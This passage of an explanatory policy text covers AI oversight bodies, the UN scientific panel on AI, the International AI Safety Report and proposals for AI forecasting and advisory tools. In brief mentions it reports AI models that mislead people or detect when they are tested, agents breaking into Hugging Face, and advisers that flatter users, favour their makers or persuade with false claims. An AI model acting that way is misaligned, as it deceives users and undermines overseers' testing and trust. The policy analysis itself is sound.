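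An alert from the panel gives the Commission legal grounds to investigate, but the panel cannot make it do so. The panel must also rely on the Commission to obtain information that a developer will not share. These limits keep the panel from becoming a gatekeeper, but a reluctant Commission could leave an alert unanswered. The Commission could not enforce the rules on these models until August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will treat the panel's warnings.

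Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. An audit doesn't depend on anyone first suspecting a danger, so it could catch problems that would never lead to an alert. But an auditor who relies on the company for business has a reason to be lenient. Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen millions of dollars, and Andersen approved its accounts in the years before both firms collapsed. A law can require audits without making the auditors independent, so the value of an audit depends heavily on who chooses the auditors, who pays them and who reads the results.

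### A body that could only publish missing answers

Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a body with no access to models. It would ask AI companies, investors and others three questions: who inside the organisation can stop a dangerous project, who outside can check its decisions, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it. An adequate answer would need a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a power to stop work that the organisation had used or tested. An organisation that had never used or tested such a power could still pass by admitting it.

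The body would publish each answer with a judgement of whether it was complete, and would keep a public list of those who had not replied. It could not inspect a model, fine anyone or stop a release. The proposal includes several protections against capture:

- It would have five to seven members, none from an organisation it judged.
- No contributor could supply more than a fifth of its money.
- Members would serve fixed three-year terms, and only the other members could remove them.
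- An organisation would see its judgement first and could publish a reply beside it.
- The body would close after two years if no AI company or investment fund had taken part.

Nobody has founded such a body yet. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose senior judges say in public whether a proposed law is sound. Parliament can ignore them, but everyone can see when it does. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they may benefit if the idea spreads.

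The body would find out who was responsible for an AI system, but not whether it was safe. A company could name the right people, describe a tested way to stop a project and still release a dangerous model. Rosenbacke and colleagues also expect companies to publish fluent answers that nobody can check, and investors to assume that the problem is under control. The body could expose such answers by marking them as incomplete, but it would have less control over what investors concluded.

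The body might also gain more power than its founders intended. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investment funds will refuse to hold shares in companies that cannot answer, hospitals will refuse to buy from them and governments will refuse to license them. If that happened, a company would need a favourable judgement to raise money and sell its products. The body would still only publish, but seven people with no legal authority could drive away a company's investors by calling the company's answer incomplete.

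## International scientific reports on AI

Testers such as METR and the UK institute examine particular models, but most countries have no testers of their own. Their governments need someone to summarize the research on how dangerous AI is becoming. Two groups of experts now do this for governments. One, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report. The other, which Bengio co-chairs, is a panel of 40 experts that the United Nations (UN) created in 2025. Neither group can compel anyone to act, and both avoid recommending policies.

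### Bengio's report

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It commissioned a report on the risks of the most advanced AI, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first version came about. A team led by Yoshua Bengio presented an interim report in May 2024 and published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, each before another summit.

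Each full edition had roughly 100 contributing experts and summarizes research on what AI can do, how it could cause harm, and how well anyone can test for or reduce the dangers. For the interim report, representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN commented on drafts and could record their disagreement. Ireland's representative complained that the tone was "excessively negative". But the British government had given Bengio full editorial control, so no representative could delete a sentence, whereas government delegates had deleted text from the climate panel's summary in 2014.

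Bengio's team leaves out recommendations partly to keep readers who disagree about policy. A minister who dislikes regulation may read a neutral summary of the evidence but would probably stop reading a report that recommended new laws.

The *International AI Safety Report* is open about how little anyone knows. Its first full edition said that future progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, and the 2026 edition still left open both a slowdown and a sharp acceleration by 2030. The 2026 edition also warned that tests before release do not reliably show how a model will behave in use, partly because some models can distinguish tests from real use.

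The United States and China were among the 30 countries that backed the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The United States did not back the 2026 edition, though more than 30 other countries and international organizations did. The United States could not stop Bengio, the report's chair, from publishing, but the lack of American support made the report less useful as common ground between the two countries that lead in AI.

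### How the UN panel began

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where the panel presents its findings. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, neither can regulate AI. The panel must report every year. It may also write shorter briefs on urgent subjects and update the Assembly up to twice a year.

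More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, chose 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and asked the General Assembly to appoint them for three years. The Assembly did so in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American diplomats argued that the UN was exceeding its mandate. Guterres said the panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing", as Euronews (2026) reported. Two Americans serve on the panel in a personal capacity.

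| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
| Who decides the wording | Bengio, as chair | The 40 members, by broad consensus |
| What governments do | Send representatives who comment on drafts | Appointed the members through the General Assembly |
| Latest edition | February 2026 | July 2026, a preliminary report |

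The resolution excludes military uses, and the panel cannot change that. The panel therefore did not assess autonomous weapons or the military aspects of chemical and biological weapons. Like the pesticide panel, it could write an accurate report and still miss a serious danger, but it told readers what it had left out and why.

### Who should have a hold on the panel

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, describes the arguments over the panel's design. The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel.

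Poorer countries had reason to want governments to guide the scientific panel. They have few AI experts and companies of their own, so without that guidance the panel might neglect Kenya's concerns in favor of California's. Richer countries also had reason to object, because any process that let Kenya ask for a study might let a more powerful government block one. The richer countries largely got their way. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, and governments do not vote on its text.

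Almost everyone wanted to keep AI companies at a distance, but four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at Microsoft. These four members may know things that academics don't, and they cannot outvote the other 36. But working by consensus gives a determined minority more influence than majority voting would.

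Panel members must declare financial, professional and personal interests. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that the first report did not explain how the panel handles these interests or settles disagreements. The report lists its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. Pierre Omidyar, who co-founded the Omidyar Network, was one of the five people Altman suggested in 2015 to oversee OpenAI's technology.

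In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. He reported that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A tie to a donor does not show that anyone changed a finding, but it makes the missing details more important, because outsiders need them to tell a harmless connection from a harmful one.

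Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the panel's secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with help from other agencies. The people who edit and help draft the reports answer to the panel on content, which should limit the office's influence.

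### Evidence that may come too late

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", a term Bengio's other report also uses. Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but if they wait for it, they may act too late. If they act before the evidence is clear, they may adopt rules that turn out to be useless.

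Whether to wait depends on how quickly the danger could arrive. Imagine that a safety rule costs a country $10 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion, and that there is a one in five chance that the disaster is on its way. Adopting the rule now costs $10 billion. The government could instead wait for next year's report, which will show whether the danger is real, and adopt the rule only if it is. If r is the chance that a real disaster strikes before the report comes out, the expected cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is:

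0.2 × [100r + 10(1 − r)] = 2 + 18r

Waiting is the better choice if r is below about 0.44. A faster report lowers r, which makes waiting safer. But a government has to estimate r before it can decide whether to wait, and nobody knows its value for most dangers from advanced AI.

The panel gave several reasons why the evidence lags behind. Companies see their models first and mostly choose which test results to give to governments. Models may have memorized the answers to public tests, and many tests are now too easy to show which of two strong models is stronger. Some models also mislead people or detect when they are being tested. The panel, citing the 2026 edition of Bengio's report, wrote that without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

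The report also listed questions it could not answer, including whether faster work on individual tasks would make whole economies more productive and how AI would affect employment. One American study found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, while a Danish study found almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. There was also little evidence about which AI rules work, so a minister whom the report convinced of a danger might still not know what to do about it.

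### Keeping recommendations out

When the two chairs presented the report at a United Nations briefing, a journalist asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine models before their release. The US government had lifted its controls on Fable 5 the night before. Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. His co-chair, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, said that leaving them out made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

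In practice, it is hard to report on AI without recommending policy. The panel wrote that "proactive investment is needed" to make AI work in more languages, and that a Global Fund on AI might help countries pool resources. Both statements are mild, but the second supports a proposal by Guterres, the head of the UN, which hosts the panel. The National wrote that the report had urged governments to cooperate more and invest in expertise. Guterres himself told governments "do not wait" when he introduced the report.

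This division of labour still has some value because a government that rejects Guterres's advice can keep using the panel's figures, just as members of Congress used the Congressional Budget Office's estimates to argue for opposite policies. That becomes harder if people come to see the report as the opening argument for a UN programme.

### Speed, review and consensus

The panel wrote that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would become three to eight times as long between one annual report and the next. Over the climate panel's cycle of five to seven years, they could become from a few hundred to about two million times as long. The trend may not last that long, but a report on today's models would still be out of date well before such a cycle ended.

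Even annual reports can fall behind events. The figures in the July report ran only to May, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within a week of the Geneva dialogue where the panel presented them. The panel can respond to such events with a brief, but Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

Speed also left less time for review. Ressa said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards. The climate panel gives outsiders several rounds of comments before it publishes, and it still published the false claim about Himalayan glaciers. A panel that writes its report in weeks will probably make more mistakes of this kind, though it can correct them in the next year's report.

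Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people with different views had to agree on it. The most disputed findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She also called it "the minimum we all agree on", which slightly overstates the agreement, since the report describes a broad consensus and not every member is expected to endorse every point. Her warning is still useful to a minister, who should expect cautious wording, as in the climate panel's early projections of sea level.

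### Independence and acceptance

Oweke argues that governments tend to trust bodies that respond to their concerns, while scientists trust bodies that governments leave alone. A body's findings can become irrelevant to policy without enough government involvement, but too much can distort them. The climate panel lets governments approve each line of its summaries, which makes it harder for them to dispute the science later. Governments that never approved the AI panel's text can more easily ignore it.

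Recent events weaken the argument for line-by-line approval. American delegates helped approve the climate panel's summaries for decades, but the United States still left that panel in January 2026. The following month it voted against the AI panel, which gives governments no such role. A hostile government can reject either kind of report, so giving governments control over the text may make reports less accurate without securing their support.

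Approval could still matter to undecided governments. Officials who spend years commenting on drafts learn the science and meet the people who produce it. Pouget and colleagues consider this process politically valuable apart from the findings. Governments with few AI experts would probably gain the most from it.

### Other ways to assess AI

Pouget and colleagues thought that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. In 2024 they proposed two separate assessments:

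- The UN would work with governments on a broad report about AI's risks and benefits, on the climate model, over several years.
- Independent scientists would write a narrower report every year on the risks of the most advanced AI, continuing Bengio's work with more countries involved.

They suggested three possible hosts for the second report: the network of national AI safety institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) or the International Science Council. But the institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD consists mostly of rich countries and the science council had less secure funding. The two groups could share some advisers and staff, but too close a connection might slow the scientists down or make the UN's process less inclusive.

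They warned the UN that a report led only by scientists might say less about the risks of AI and still not win the acceptance that comes from involving governments. The UN chose something close to this. Its panel writes a report every year without government approval, covering seven broad areas, from agriculture to children's safety. The panel warned of possible "catastrophic outcomes" and wrote that reliable ways to control highly autonomous AI were lacking, so it did not play down the gravest risks. But it had to fit them into the same short report as many other subjects.

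The world now has two assessments, the Safety Report and the UN's, but they are less useful as a check on each other because both are fast and led by scientists, and Bengio has a leading role in both. The UN panel's 39 other members can overrule him, and they elected him co-chair knowing his views. But he also leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, so people who disagree with his approach have a reason to want at least one assessment that he does not lead.

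A large research conference could run the process instead. Conferences already find reviewers for thousands of AI papers a year, and scientists from rival countries attend them. In April 2025, researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore alongside a major AI conference and agreed on priorities for safety research. But technology companies sponsor many of these conferences and employ many of their attendees. Governments would be even less connected to the result than they are to the UN panel. As at Asilomar, the organizers would decide who took part, and the researchers would assess their own field.

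### What the reports have changed so far

The Safety Report's effects are easiest to trace in other reports. The UN panel's report cited the 2026 edition, but this is weak evidence of influence because Bengio worked on both. In June 2025, experts advising the governor of California cited the first full edition in a report on AI policy. California then drew on their work for the AI law that Anthropic supported. The Safety Report may have helped shape that law, but it was one of many sources, and California legislators had begun writing AI safety bills before its first edition.

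The Geneva dialogue on 6 and 7 July gave the UN panel a large audience. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The diplomats who chaired the meeting later published a summary, whose main themes included the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, the need for more expertise and infrastructure, and the protection of children. All three are also prominent in the panel's report.

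But governments cared about these subjects before they could read the panel's report. The UN had been holding consultations since January, two months before the panel first met. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the consultations drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to put building expertise and infrastructure first, while most others put safety first. The match between the report and the summary therefore doesn't pass Dahl's test for influence. The panel may simply have understood what governments wanted to discuss.

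It is even harder to find a government that changed a law, a budget or a decision about a particular model because of the UN report. The dialogue could not adopt binding rules, and no treaty lets governments turn the panel's findings into limits on AI, the way the ozone treaty lets them limit chemicals. At the end of September, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) still found no consensus among governments and companies about the risks, the safeguards or who should set them. The panel's next annual report will go to the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

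## AI systems as advisers

The UN panel on AI publishes one report a year, which is too slow for a minister who has to decide something this week. An AI system can answer her within minutes. Several groups want to build AI advisers that forecast events, check claims and help citizens and governments make decisions. Early versions of some of these tools already exist. Such an adviser would have no official authority, but the company that trained it could gain a great deal of power if most people came to depend on it.

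### Two designs

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) lists 19 tools of this kind. Forethought is a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

One of the tools is forecasting on demand, which Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) calls "ambient superforecasting". Suppose a minister asks how dangerous virus laboratories will be in two years. The system would:

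1. Turn her question into several narrower ones that will have clear answers, such as whether any laboratory will report an accidental infection by a certain date. She could help choose among them.
2. Look up how often similar things have happened before, then search for other evidence, perhaps including her ministry's own files.
3. Put a probability on each answer.
4. Summarise the results and explain how the questions it answered differ from the one she asked.

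It could also warn her when she asks about a subject on which its past forecasts were poor. Forethought thinks a basic version is already feasible. But today's AI systems often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything in their training data, as some of the most important questions are.

Another tool would rate how reliable public figures are. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes how it would work:

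1. The tool collects a person's past public statements.
2. It picks out a sample of claims, records when the person made them, and sorts them into facts, predictions and promises.
3. An AI system compares the facts with primary sources, the predictions with what happened, and the promises with what the person did.
4. The tool gives a rating for each kind of claim, and readers can see how it reached the rating.

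A senator might be reliable about medicine but promise too much about budgets. Forethought puts the cost at anywhere from a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person. People could try to protect their ratings by saying only dull things or deleting old mistakes, so the tool would track that too. On disputed subjects, users could choose which sources to trust. This seems sensible, but supporters of rival parties might then see different ratings for the same senator. If search engines showed everyone the same rating, whoever ran the tool would become a gatekeeper.

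### How well AI systems forecast

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so AI models cannot have memorised the answers. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets and the rest from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described Cassi, one of the leading systems. Cassi breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and gives a final answer.

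Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to play down the result, but the comparison does get weaker as the human forecasts get older. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most questions resolved so far had short deadlines. On questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters see the market price, which is itself a forecast. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the prices they were given.

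Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professionals answer the same questions as the AI systems, or "bots", each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of the best bots as a team. Zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
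|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better. But the four best individual forecasters that season were all human, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the top ten.

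In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth, and that one developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. When many people bet, a few will make large gains by luck, so the series of matches against professionals is better evidence. de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes such a system, wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a year earlier he had not thought AI systems were close to human performance, but now he did.

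AI systems are about as good as skilled people at forecasting events over the next few months. They can also explain their reasoning, which may matter more to ministers, who have often ignored probabilities given without reasons. Results from these short-term forecasts do not show how well AI systems forecast the dangers of a technology that does not exist yet.

### Goldhaber's argument

Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that AI advisers could help humanity avoid a dangerous race. He is worried about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design more capable successors, which design still more capable ones, and progress speeds up beyond anyone's control. His argument has three premises:

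1. People trust AI advisers and turn to them for advice.
2. The advisers deserve this trust, because they consistently use reliable methods to find out what is true and avoid deceiving themselves.
3. The advisers share enough of their methods that different advisers, and the people they advise, can trust one another's reasoning.

Goldhaber concludes that if all three hold, the advisers will warn against an intelligence explosion if it is dangerous, and people will be able to coordinate around the warning. He imagines this happening in two ways. Citizens everywhere might learn that they stand to lose from a race and that everyone else has reached the same conclusion, so that a large majority demands a halt. Or governments might all receive good strategic advice, understand their strategic situation, and find an agreement that leaves each of them better off.

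Goldhaber opposes uncontrolled intelligence explosions, but he does not want anyone to build that opinion into AI advisers. He thinks people would have no reason to trust an answer that developers had decided in advance.

#### Would rivals trust the advisers, and should they?

Many people already ask chatbots for advice, but an AI adviser would have to be trusted across borders. American and Chinese officials each have good reason to doubt an adviser trained by a company in the other's country. Goldhaber also worries about "truth-washing", in which every developer claims that its AI is truthful and users may not be able to tell which claims are justified.

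His other doubts are mostly about whether the advisers would deserve trust. They might flatter users and reinforce their existing beliefs. AI companies have a strong incentive to train them to play down catastrophic risks. It may be too hard to check whether policy advice is wise, and building wise advisers may take longer than building clever ones. Good scores on ForecastBench do little to answer these doubts, because nobody can score a warning about an intelligence explosion until it is too late to act on it.

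Advisers that share methods can also share mistakes. Suppose three advisers each have a one in five chance of being wrong about whether an AI project is dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or less than 1%. If they rely on the same data and methods and make the same mistakes, the chance is 20%, and their agreement will look just as convincing. Rivals need shared methods to understand each other's advice, but their advisers also need some independence, or the rivals learn little from their agreement.

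#### When interests conflict

Even perfect advisers might not stop a race. In the earlier example, a country got 5 for racing alone and 4 for joint restraint, so reliable news that its rival would hold back made racing more attractive.

Facts about the danger itself could help more. Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if the AI stays under control and nothing if it does not. If c is the chance of losing control, racing alone is worth:

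5 × (1 − c)

The expected payoff from racing alone is less than 4 when c is above 0.2. If both countries' advisers put c at 30%, each country does better by holding back, as long as the other does too. But if one adviser says 30% and the other says 10%, the second country expects 4.5 from racing alone, so it will race.

Goldhaber's hope therefore depends on whether the danger outweighs the prize, and on whether rivals agree about how large the danger is. Participants convened by the Forecasting Research Institute still disagreed about the size of the danger after weeks of discussion. AI advisers might come closer to agreement if they can examine far more evidence, but if the evidence is thin, they may disagree for the same reasons people do.

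Rivals who agreed about the danger would still have to check that the other side was holding back. Goldhaber expects the advisers to suggest equipment and institutions to do this checking. Forethought also proposes AI systems that could inspect secret projects and report only whether the projects complied with an agreement.

### Who would gain power

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks tools like these would make it harder to seize power. Her note *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* points out that control of information has often played a large part in coups and in the decline of democracies. She told 80,000 Hours that a small number of soldiers can sometimes take over a country because everyone else believes they have already won. Officers might not give in if they could quickly find out that most of the army had stayed in its barracks.

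Hadshar thinks it could be enough for journalists, lawyers and a few important officials to use the tools. She deliberately wrote the note as a one-sided case, expecting others to argue against it, and her own interview contains some of the best objections.

She expects people to learn about the world mainly through AI systems, partly because events will move too fast for anyone to follow without them. A company or government could then train a model to filter information in its own interest, in ways users would struggle to notice. It would control the evidence people relied on, like the office with the only accident records.

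Hadshar also expects powerful organisations to have better advisers than everyone else. Governments and large technology companies have more data, and they may keep the best models for themselves. Today even a billionaire has to wait while human experts investigate a question, but money could soon buy millions of copies of an AI system that work much faster. Forethought also worries that the rich could use its own forecasting tool to outmanoeuvre others and get richer, if a larger computing budget always buys better foresight.

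Dependence on AI advice would further increase the supplier's power. Forethought writes that good enough forecasting systems might become "almost mandatory to consult". Officials who stopped practising their own judgement would then be like the mayor who let her engineers go because the flood office was always right. Goldhaber's doubts also include this slippery slope, on which people gradually lose control of decisions.

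#### How persuasive AI systems are

A persuasive adviser can mislead people even if they try to judge its arguments for themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasiveness in four experiments with 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, supported the study.

In the first three experiments, people rated how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human persuader. Nobody told them which it was. Afterwards they rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems changed opinions more than any group of people did:

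| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

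In a fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they said more. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. At full speed, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

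These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on a new donation decision. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas an adviser may talk to the same minister every day. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

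By the definitions used here, advice counts as influence rather than power only if people stay free to check it. Hardly anyone can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, so a fast adviser could gain some power over its users without hiding anything. The company that builds it would have more power, since it can decide which positions its AI will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and campaign groups compete with richer rivals, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, if they can get equally good systems.

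### Finding the truth and earning the right amount of trust

Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) separates two kinds of work on epistemics, the ways people work out what is true. The first is making AI systems better at forecasting, research and analysis. The second is improving how society uses what these systems find, so that it trusts them neither too little nor too much. This second kind of work is needed if governments ignore an excellent AI forecaster, or if everyone believes a mediocre one.

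Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* says that as AI systems take over more research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. It argues that the hard part will be getting people to trust the right ones, and making sure that the tools find the truth in areas where nobody can easily check.

The forecasting results fit this view. Bots nearly caught up with professionals in about two years, while American intelligence agencies struggled for a decade to make use of a prediction market. But the two kinds of work are hard to separate on the questions that matter most. If nobody can tell whether an adviser is right about an intelligence explosion, developers don't know how to improve the adviser and users don't know how much to trust it.

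Forethought also fears that people will get stuck with a mediocre early tool, which could win many users, recommend itself and disparage its rivals, and then be hard to replace. Finnveden gives a reason to start early anyway. People may agree to use a reliable method while they still expect it to support their beliefs, but oppose it once they learn that it doesn't.

### Proposed safeguards

Finnveden suggests that groups with different political views train their own truth-seeking AI systems and see whether the answers converge. He also thinks companies, governments and opposition parties may need access to powerful AI advisers at about the same time, so that they can check one another. This would weaken any single supplier's control. It works best if the systems are built separately, because products based on one company's model would share that model's mistakes.

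Independent groups could also test AI systems for honesty and publish the results. In one of Forethought's tests, the examiner describes the same dispute twice, changing only which company is involved. The system fails if it judges its own maker more kindly than a competitor. Other tests would check whether the system flatters users or gives different audiences contradictory answers. Finnveden adds an experiment in which people answer questions on a subject after discussing related topics with the AI. If they do worse than they did before the discussion, the AI may be misleading them. Developers might train their systems to pass particular tests, so Forethought suggests changing the tests from time to time.

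Finnveden would also consider laws against paying a developer to make its AI favour the payer. He is more cautious about banning false statements by AI systems, because whoever enforced the ban could use it to push a political agenda.

Open records of sources would make it easier to check individual claims. Forethought's proposed system would break a text into claims, trace each to the original evidence, and flag groups of sources that only cite one another. It would give little weight to AI answers without sources, which would encourage developers to provide sources. *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* also proposes attaching details of origin and authorship to documents and data.

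With such records, a minister could check a random sample of an adviser's claims. If one in five claims were false, a sample of five would include at least one false claim about two-thirds of the time. But an adviser could pass this check and still mislead her by leaving something out, as the pesticide panel did when it never looked at the farm workers. A second adviser from a rival supplier would be more likely to notice the omission.
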